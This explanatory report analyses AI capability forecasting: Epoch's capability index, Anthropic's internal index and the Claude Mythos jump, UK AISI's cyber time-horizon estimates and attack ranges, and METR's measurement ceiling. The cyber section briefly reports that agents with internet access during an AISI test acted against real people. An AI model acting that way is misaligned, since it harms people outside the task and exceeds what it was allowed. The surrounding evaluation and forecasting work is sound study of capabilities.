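A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch judged the curves on data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch mainly compared the curves by their root-mean-square error, a kind of average error that gives large errors more weight, over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch had chosen the six-month period in advance, as a compromise between forecasting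 a useful distance ahead and having enough data to check the forecasts.

It also prepared each data set in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. One version used only record-setting models, for example, and another filled in the days between records, because a burst of releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

To check how robust the winning curve was, Epoch left out one observation at a time, or a block of 10% in the daily data, and compared the errors again. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. This threshold is low, because with 20 observations one trial makes up 5%, so leaving out a single model can be enough for a curve to qualify. Epoch calls the technique approximate and doesn't present it as a formal test.

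Three measures, the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023. The best forecasts for all three came from fitting separate trends for reasoning models and other models. In that fit, reasoning models start at a higher level and then improve roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch cautions that "reasoning" stands for several changes that came within a few months of each other, including the use of more computing power when a model answers and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

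The comparison is stricter than a fit to past data, but it still relies on hindsight, because Epoch chose the eight curves in 2026, when it knew how well reasoning models had done. A forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to fit a separate line to those models.

### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML V2 a single straight line forecast best. Epoch offers two explanations, which have different consequences.

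One possible explanation is that WeirdML tests something developers have not been training for. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, whereas recent reinforcement learning has concentrated on other settings. If this is right, progress on WeirdML really was steady, and the acceleration elsewhere covers a narrower range of skills than the term "AI capabilities" suggests.

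The other explanation is that Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test would probably miss a bend even if one existed. The first forecasts for this measure also start from data up to January 2025, several months after o1-preview, so none of them predicts across the change. If this explanation is right, the WeirdML results are weak evidence for or against acceleration.

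### Why the best curves disagree about the future

Several of the steepening curves came close to the reasoning split on each measure, so Epoch does not give a precise growth rate. The data do not determine which curve is right. In Epoch's current table, for example, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, o1-mini 136.6 in September 2024 and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March 2026. A bent line, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can each pass exactly through all three scores.

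| Curve through the three scores | June 2026 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Bent line | 162.5 | 181 |
| Quadratic | 163.7 | 193 |
| Exponential | 164.5 | 206 |
| Hyperbola | 165.3 | 240 |

Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and scored 162.5, which matches the bent line's prediction exactly. But the 90% interval for the score, 159.3 to 165.8, contains all four predictions. Six months after GPT-5.4 Pro, the curves are only 7 points apart, about the width of that interval, so a test based on six-month errors has little power to separate them. A year later they are nearly 60 points apart, and the hyperbola becomes infinite in October 2028.

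A hyperbola can fit a few years of data even if no underlying process could continue to infinity, so that last date isn't a reliable forecast. A curve's success over six months doesn't justify extending it over two years, which is roughly the period that matters to someone commissioning a new set of tests.

### Does a point mean anything?

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on how people measure AI, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A ranking isn't enough to support a claim about acceleration, which requires a scale on which equal steps stand for equal gains.

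The bend depends on how the index spaces its scores. If each point below the best score of April 2024 counted as 1.85 points, the models would all keep their order, but the bend would disappear.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the index's absolute values are meaningless and that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate as the index. It says that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress, and that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The logistic formula gives this some support because it uses the same gap in ability to predict scores on many benchmarks at once. If the scale were stretched arbitrarily, those predictions would fail unless the formula changed too.

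But when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic S-curve with a straight ramp from 0% to 100%, the fit was about equally good, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. The size of a point, and therefore the apparent shape of progress, depends partly on the choice of model. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year is a doubling about every seven months, and 15.5 points a year is a doubling about every four. Steady growth in points is then exponential growth in the time horizon in minutes, and neither unit is a more direct measure of capability.

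The evidence can support the claim that the index rose 85% faster, but not that AI improved 85% faster, because nobody has a unit for measuring AI improvement. People who build tests can avoid some of this difficulty by asking when a model will reach a given score on a particular benchmark. That date doesn't depend on the unit, although any forecast of it still depends on the scale on which the forecaster draws the trend line.

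### New benchmarks and shared errors

People write new benchmarks to challenge current models. Since 2024, many of these have tested mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, while developers were training models for the same skills. As these benchmarks enter the index, its single measure of ability may shift towards what the newest models do best. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards also have steeper slopes, about 1.5 times as steep by one critic's calculation, so they separate models more sharply. The critic suggests that this change in the tests could produce a bend in the index even if the models had improved steadily.

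Ho and colleagues refitted the scale on 100 random selections of benchmarks and got a median speed of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set. They also compared recent benchmarks with and without published results from any leading developer. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on those with published results, equal to about two months of progress at the post-2024 rate, but chance could easily explain the difference.

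These results count against the suspicion that developers inflate the index by training for particular benchmarks. They are weaker evidence against a shift in the whole collection of benchmarks, because random selections from it would shift too. Ho and colleagues also used those selections to check the average speed, while the dispute is about the change in speed.

Epoch cites METR's series as corroboration, but the agreement is loose, since Epoch dates METR's acceleration to October 2024 and puts it at 40%. The series may not be independent evidence either. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the best models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones around the time of the acceleration. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up then, as it would in an index that had just added benchmarks with the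 same property. The mathematics index adds little independent evidence because it relies on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, all of which Ho and colleagues also used to build the general scale.

WeirdML is a single benchmark with no such join, and it shows no acceleration. That would be expected if the acceleration in the index were an artefact, but also if developers had trained for other things, so the result favours neither account. However, an artefact is a poor explanation for o1-mini's score, which was four points above that of the best non-reasoning model of the same month on a scale fitted to all the models together. Sharper tests can exaggerate a lead, but they can't make a weaker model score higher than a stronger one. Most likely, reasoning models brought a real improvement whose size the index may overstate.

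Epoch AI acknowledges that the three measures showing acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. This matters for safety evaluations because a dangerous skill such as guiding a novice through laboratory work is much harder to check than a proof or a program. Epoch says it would like to add benchmarks from other fields, but few cover a wide enough range of models.

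### The slope since September 2024

The index has not visibly sped up since 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The non-reasoning models last set a record of their own in February 2025, so the two rates cover different periods. The overall record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

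## Claude Mythos Preview: one jump read as acceleration and as trend

Epoch AI's public index has climbed at a steady rate since late 2024. Anthropic keeps its own version, and Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend on it. Within weeks of the announcement, some analysts had read the score as the possible start of much faster progress, while others saw it as roughly in line with the field's trend.

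### How Anthropic built its index

In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI) as a way to notice acceleration. One of the company's safety thresholds concerns AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and a steeper rise in the index could be a sign of that.

The AECI uses the same statistical method as the public index. It covers about 300 models, most from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results with Epoch's, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ones.

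Anthropic draws the trend line using only the Claude models that set a record, each at its best setting. This leaves few points, but Anthropic thinks the line has been steady enough for a real departure to show. Mythos's score is imprecise because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

### From a slope ratio to months of progress

Anthropic tested for acceleration with a slope ratio, as Epoch did, but it fixed the breakpoint instead of estimating its date from the data. It tried each of the three models before Mythos as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

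An essay on the jump, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, gives the slopes at both ends of that range. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the AECI rises by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it. With the break at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, the slopes are 15.7 and 67.4. The later slope is so steep because Mythos is the only model after that break. Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 adds an ordinary result to the later period, which lowers the slope.

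The essay's title comes from the steeper version, in which progress is 4.28 times as fast as before. At that rate, the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos equal 8.6 months of earlier progress.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a simpler measure. Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and measured how far the newer models were above it. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than a month ahead, which Anthropic considers within the error of the old trend.

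The table makes the estimates comparable. Its third row uses the essay's reading of Anthropic's graph, which gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos.

| Calculation | Progress at the old rate | Time taken | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio, break at Opus 4.6 | 8.6 months | 2 months | 6.6 months |
| Slope ratio, break at Opus 4.5 | 8.2 months | 4.4 months | 3.8 months |
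| Gap of 8 points since Opus 4.6 | 6.1 months | 2 months | 4.1 months |
| Height above the eight-model line | 7.1 months | 2 months | 5.1 months |

The 8.6-month figure doesn't match the essay's own reading of the graph. At 67.4 points a year, the AECI would gain about 11 points in two months, but the graph shows a gain of about 8. The essay acknowledges that this reading may be off. The fitted line may also start below Opus 4.6's score, which would make its rise to Mythos larger than the gap between the two models' scores. The graph in the later card shows an even smaller gap of about 7 points. Six or seven months of progress in two months is therefore a better description than eight.

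### One point after the break

A small change in the date of one model can greatly change the slope ratio. If Mythos gained 8 points in the 61 days after Opus 4.6, the rate is 48 points a year, three times the old slope. The ratio would have been six if Anthropic had announced the same model a month earlier, and two if it had done so a month later. With the date unchanged, an error of 3 points in the gain moves the ratio to 1.9 or 4.2.

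The height above the trend line is less sensitive to timing because calculating it doesn't involve dividing by a short interval. A month's delay would reduce the height only from 5.8 points to 4.7, and the lead from five months to four.

The chart dates Mythos by its announcement, but Anthropic staff had already been using the model for weeks. Other models are also used internally before they are announced, so this delay distorts the trend only if its length has changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests the delay may have become shorter. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos to the public, so it had less reason to wait for further tests and safeguards. On the usual schedule, the same model might have been announced later and looked less exceptional.

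A score 5.8 points above the line is more surprising if the earlier models were tightly clustered around it. For eight evenly spaced models, a standard 95% prediction interval for the next one extends about three times the typical scatter in each direction. Mythos would be far outside the interval if the scatter were 1 point, which gives 3 points either way, but just inside it if the scatter were 2 points, which gives 6. Mythos's own score is also uncertain, and Anthropic calls its error bars "quite large".

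Repeating such a test with every release will also produce a false break eventually. Anthropic checked for this by refitting the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. The card gives no figures from this check, so outsiders can't tell how often earlier Claude models would have looked like breaks.

### Was AI already speeding up Anthropic's research?

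A slope ratio measures how much progress has sped up but doesn't identify the cause. Anthropic's threshold applies only when AI itself has doubled the pace of progress. Most of the range from 1.86 to 4.3 is above 2, so Anthropic could not rely on the ratio to decide that Mythos had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details of the advance are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

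The order of events partly supports Anthropic, because any help from AI in building Mythos came mostly from earlier, weaker models. But for the same reason, the index would show Mythos's effect on research only in its successors' scores.

Anthropic also followed up on several early claims that Mythos had independently made a major research contribution. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases Mythos had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified. Staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimates that this less than doubles overall progress, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas.

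### A larger model

Mythos could be above the trend line because Anthropic trained a much bigger model, without any lasting change in the speed of progress. The blogger Zvi prefers this explanation in *Claude Mythos #3*. Mythos is both newer and larger than the Opus models that had defined the trend, and it should gain from both differences.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use. He takes this as a sign that the model is about five times as large. Price is an imperfect guide to size, because a company can also charge more for a better or scarcer product.

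Estimates of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, are less helpful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, this roughly matches the long-run trend in training compute. Mythos could still have been an unusually large increase in compute for Anthropic, but the essay found no reliable figures for the company's other recent models to compare it with.

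Opus 4.7 provides better evidence on whether Mythos's jump came from its size or from improved methods. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos, and conceded that it did not match the unreleased model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). It scored about 4.5 points below Mythos on the AECI. A general improvement in Anthropic's methods should have lifted both models, whereas greater size would have lifted only Mythos. Zvi therefore argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the result strengthened the case for size.

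Opus 4.7's place on the old trend line counts against a company-wide jump in early 2026, though less so if Anthropic had finished most of the work on the model before it had the new methods. It is little evidence of whether Mythos would speed up later work, because nine days was far too short for Mythos to have contributed much to a successor, except through its earlier use inside the company.

Even if Mythos's size explains the jump, the jump may not be a one-off. Todd expects an unusually large increase in compute to bring forward gains that would otherwise have come later, since a developer can't keep increasing compute at that rate. Zvi agrees that Mythos didn't break the trend given its size, but considers the renewed ability to make larger models useful a break in itself. If Anthropic can repeat the step, the next larger model may also be above the trend line.

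### Two indices, one set of scores

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. A different but equally reasonable selection could make Mythos look stronger or weaker. Anthropic calculated its error bars from 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. Like the random selections that Ho and colleagues used, these error bars can't reveal a bias in the whole collection.

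Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic work, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. Results can also differ between tests in the same field. On Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend, but according to *How good is Mythos?* its score on a Microsoft security benchmark was almost exactly on trend.

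The technology writer Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to the scale of the public index to plot Mythos beside models from OpenAI and Google. In Zvi's account of the chart, Mythos is still above the line for Claude models, but it doesn't stand out among the models from all three companies. Earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's, and Mythos was narrowly ahead.

The conversion put Mythos at about 161. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, starting from o1-mini in September 2024, the best model would have scored about 158.6 in early April. Mythos was about two months ahead of the field, a lead well within the uncertainty of a score at that level. Todd heard that even 161 was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had fixed the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 when it set its scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Naam said he had used Claude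 Opus for the conversion, and found one older model whose score did not match the public figure.

Todd at first said that the public and private indices gave different pictures of Mythos. A reader pointed out that Naam's chart and Anthropic's used the same AECI scores, and Todd accepted the correction. Naam had no results from the public benchmarks, so his chart can't show whether the tests Anthropic chose made Mythos look more capable than it was.

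Converting the scores to a scale that differs only in its zero point and unit size doesn't remove the bend, because the ratios between slopes stay the same. Mythos is still five months ahead of the trend of earlier Claude models. It looks less exceptional only when the trend line also includes other companies' models.

Greenblatt disputed that Naam's analysis was meaningful. Zvi found the conversion useful but thought the comparison was the wrong way to judge a trend. He expected Mythos to have the same relative weaknesses that held earlier Claude models back on the public index, so if it no longer falls behind, something has changed at Anthropic. Todd thinks Anthropic may have caught up with the field, which a company can do only once. After that, its pace depends on the field's.

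The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about language models, wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. A month later, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he cited Naam's chart as evidence that Mythos was "not actually far off trend". That fairly describes Mythos's place in the field as a whole, and it doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about its own models. It also doesn't independently confirm the field's trend, because the score came from Anthropic.

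Which trend line to use depends on the purpose. An institute that wants to know when any company will reach a given ability should follow the trend for the whole field, which Mythos changed little. Someone preparing tests for Anthropic's next model should pay more attention to the trend for Claude models and allow for models that arrive five months early.

### Evidence from outside the benchmarks

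Because one score can't settle the matter, Todd looked for acceleration elsewhere. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. However, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have grown faster each year even if each company's growth rate had stayed constant. For example, if one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

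Anthropic's revenue growth did speed up in the first quarter of 2026, to an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubts this pace can continue, because there isn't enough computing power to serve that many customers.

The price of computing power is another indirect sign. If AI workers become more valuable, companies should bid more for the chips that run them. Rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. The rise could mean that AI was improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, or that a few popular coding products had caused a temporary shortage.

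Todd also doubts that AI assistance had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to explain the jump. He thinks the most plausible explanation is a chance result, perhaps combined with catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute. He doesn't rule out a feedback loop, or that models have learned general skills in planning and correcting errors that will keep making longer tasks easier.

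### What the next models could show

The readings imply different scores for Anthropic's later models. The table shows how far above or below Mythos the company's best available new model would score if each pattern continued from April 2026.

| Pattern after Mythos | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest fitted slope, 67.4 points a year | +17 | +34 | +67 |
| Gentlest fitted slope, 28.8 points a year | +7 | +14 | +29 |
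| Old slope, starting from Mythos's level | +3 | +7 | +14 |
| Return to the old line | −2 | +1 | +8 |

A feedback loop or a lasting gain in general skills would put later models in one of the top two rows. The third row is more likely if Anthropic caught up with the field, or if it can keep training models of Mythos's size but not much larger ones. The last row fits a fluke, or a burst of compute that brought later gains forward. If the benchmarks overstated Mythos's abilities, independent tests of the same model could show this before a successor is released.

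*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* worked out an extreme case. If time horizons kept pace with the AECI, Mythos would have a horizon of 87 hours. If that horizon then doubled every month, by the end of 2026 AI systems would be able to complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The essay did not present this outcome as likely and described Mythos as probably an outlier. The 87-hour starting point was also doubtful, since METR's later 95% interval for an early version of Mythos had an upper bound of 55 hours.

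Todd suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. The middle rows of the table differ by only about 4 points after three months, so a single release that summer might not distinguish them. Anthropic also counts only record-setting models, which adds a further delay. A model on the old trend line would not beat Mythos until about 10 September. Until some model beats Mythos, the calculated slope ratio would stay high even if progress had already returned to its earlier pace.

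## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber forecasts and their revisions

The argument over Claude Mythos Preview relied mostly on scores that Anthropic had calculated itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on its own hacking tasks and compared the results with its earlier estimates of the trend. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends, and the institute did not offer a third figure.

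### What the institute measures

The estimates come from AISI's "narrow" cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The institute timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates each model's time horizon from its success rates, much as METR does for software.

AISI estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model can use up to 2.5 million tokens on each. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so this cap limits how long it can work.

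The institute deliberately keeps the token cap low because without it, the newest models succeed too often for their horizons to be calculated. In its larger simulations it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks models would probably do better with more. Recent models gain the most from a bigger budget, so the cap understates their ability more than that of older models and probably makes progress look slower. Later that summer, the institute reported that raising such caps does change how fast frontier models appear to improve.

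AISI doesn't explain why it uses 80% reliability when METR's headline figures use 50%. One practical advantage is that the 80% horizon is shorter, so models take longer to outgrow the tasks. The November estimate was 8 months at both reliability levels.

### From 8 months to 4.7

The 8-month figure appeared in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute's first public account of trends across its tests. The 50% horizon on its cyber tasks had risen from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute called 8 months "an estimated upper bound", which allowed for faster growth from the start, and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

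Part of the drop in the doubling time to 4.7 months may come from a change of method. The first estimate used results going back to 2023, while the second starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. METR's doubling times also fall when the trend line starts later. The two estimates also differ in how they determined the time tasks take people, since the *Trends Report* relied entirely on experts' estimates. AISI doesn't separate these effects from a real acceleration.

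The later figure doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But this check can't detect errors in the tasks or the human times, because those are the same for every model.

### Two models and six long tasks

Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and also solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the token cap.

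By a rough calculation, this was far from both trends. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, with its 16-minute horizon, in late September 2025. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings. Models would reach eight hours in August 2027 if each doubling took 4.7 months, and in January 2029 if each took 8 months. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, but even if the line was at 32 minutes that autumn, the earlier date would still be April 2027.

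However, solving six tasks doesn't establish an eight-hour horizon. Suppose a model either always solves a given task or never does, which is roughly the pattern in METR's data. A model that can solve only 61% of hacking tasks this long would still have a 5% chance of solving all six in a random sample. Six successes therefore can't rule out a success rate well below 80% at the usual 95% confidence level. More attempts at the same six tasks wouldn't help much, and neither does a second model that solves them.

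AISI evaluated both models in the spring of 2026, which is also too short a period to establish a new rate of progress. A single jump followed by the old rate would fit the results as well as a new, faster rate would. GPT-5.5's results did make it less likely that the jump was peculiar to Anthropic, and according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took them as a sign that the gains were not limited to a single model family.

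AISI was therefore right to say it was "too early to tell" whether the pace had changed. But more results from the same suite could not have settled the question, because stronger models would also score near 100% on the six long tasks. The uncertainty also did not justify continuing to plan with the old trend line, because even if the jump was a one-off and the 4.7-month rate resumed, it would resume from the higher level.

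### The comparison with METR

As further support, AISI fitted a trend to METR's 80% time horizons for leading models from OpenAI's o1-preview onwards. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months.

The two series are not fully independent, because they cover many of the same models over the same period and both convert success rates into human working time. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, and both organisations have few human timings for their longest tasks. If human time is a poor measure of difficulty for AI, or if developers have concentrated on skills that a computer can check automatically, both trends will be distorted in the same direction. The agreement between the series makes it less likely that a peculiarity of AISI's tasks produced the fast growth, but it is much weaker evidence that the ability to attack real networks doubles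 every four or five months.

The agreement also covers only the period before the jump. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time in METR's data from 4.2 months to 4.0. If the trend was fitted to about ten evenly spaced models, that change implies Mythos was only about half a doubling, or two months, above the earlier trend line. It was much further above the trend on AISI's tasks, perhaps because it was unusually good at hacking or because AISI's few long tasks suited it. Either way, METR's data provide little evidence of a large jump in April.

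### "The Last Ones"

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10. The institute then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a difference at least that large more than a third of the time.

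A second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done so before. AISI had cautioned that the earlier version's failure there did not show that it couldn't attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections.

The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July the leading models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had almost completed the full simulation in "The Last Ones". Once every leading model finishes a range, evaluators can still compare how much time and money each one needs, but they can't tell from that range how much harder a network each model could handle.

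Even a perfect record on this range would leave much unknown about real attacks. Its designers built in a route to the goal, so a model that completes the range has found a route that people already knew. AISI acknowledged in July that its ranges also lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

Commercial testers had run into the same problem earlier. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. By the end of 2025 the company considered these benchmarks "useless", according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Armadin has a commercial interest in this view because it sells AI-based security testing, but AISI's results are consistent with it. Slater wants new tests to use longer attacks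 in realistic environments and to measure how much effort each attack takes.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder cyber range, called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no attack route built in on purpose. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

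Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. On 1 December, the institute announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, succeeded in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

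| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports different times and costs for the two Astra models, although their success rates don't distinguish them.

A setup error makes the prediction harder to judge. It gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. AISI had therefore predicted the result of a harder test than the one it ran, and nobody knows whether the Astra models would have solved the intended version. The error was in the range itself, so it presumably helped GPT-5.6 Sol too and is unlikely to explain the gap between the models. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve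 hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will have separate tests for starting outside the network and starting inside it.

The result could overstate or understate the threat to real organisations. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict the public versions, and the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned that the result was not proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But a better agent setup, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on these results, and the institute calls them a floor.

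A single range can also make progress look more abrupt than it is, because a model either reaches the goal or doesn't. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on graded challenges that use real software and hardware, again without planted weaknesses. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". This is still a large improvement, but the test can measure further ones. The difficulty labels are less reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

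### Where the estimate stands

AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 shows no newer doubling time, so its February estimate of 4.7 months appears to be the latest. In May the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun, but in December it called progress since April "striking" and said there was no evidence that "this acceleration" would slow, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

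The evidence that models are highly capable is much stronger than it was in May, but the evidence about how fast they are improving is not. AISI could estimate a doubling time from the narrow suite because it had many tasks with human completion times. In May, AISI said it had too few ranges to estimate time horizons from them. Results on Zero Energy can show that the Astra models are ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not by how many doublings.

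The institute has also mostly underestimated progress. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports the institute as saying that progress in 2026 outran its forecasts even though it kept revising them upwards. Forecasters who use all their evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The February revision, the two spring models and Zero Energy were three surprises in a row on the fast side, which would happen one time in eight if surprises in either direction were equally likely. They suggest a bias but don't prove it, especially since the 8-month figure was only an upper bound.

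A test's builders have to allow for AI progress both during construction and afterwards. If the best model's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it will roughly double during a five-month build. For the test to last another year, its hardest tasks would have to be about 12 times as long as the best model's horizon when work began. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, they would have to be about four times as long.

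Security problems can also delay evaluations. In August, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents given internet access during a test acted against real people. It could not resume most of its testing until the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

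## Tests too short for the models: GPT-5.6 Sol and METR's task suite

Claude Mythos Preview was too strong for METR's tasks as well as AISI's. On 8 May 2026, METR added the model to its chart of time horizons, with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR's estimates of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on one scoring decision.

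### Where the ceiling comes from

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, and an attempt with a nearly certain result barely changes that curve. For a given slope, the information one attempt provides about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.02 when p is 98%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes, so those tasks locate its horizon about as well as six tasks that it solves half the time.

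Measuring strong models therefore requires long tasks, but only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Suppose that all five take exactly 16 hours, and that the curve has a slope of β = 1, so that a model with horizon h solves a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). If a model solves three of the five, the best estimate of its horizon from these tasks alone is 24 hours. If it solves four, the estimate is 64 hours. If it solves all five, there is no best estimate, because a longer horizon always fits better.

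A test suite reaches its measurement ceiling when the model no longer fails any of the tasks. The suite can still show that the model's time horizon is long, but not how long.

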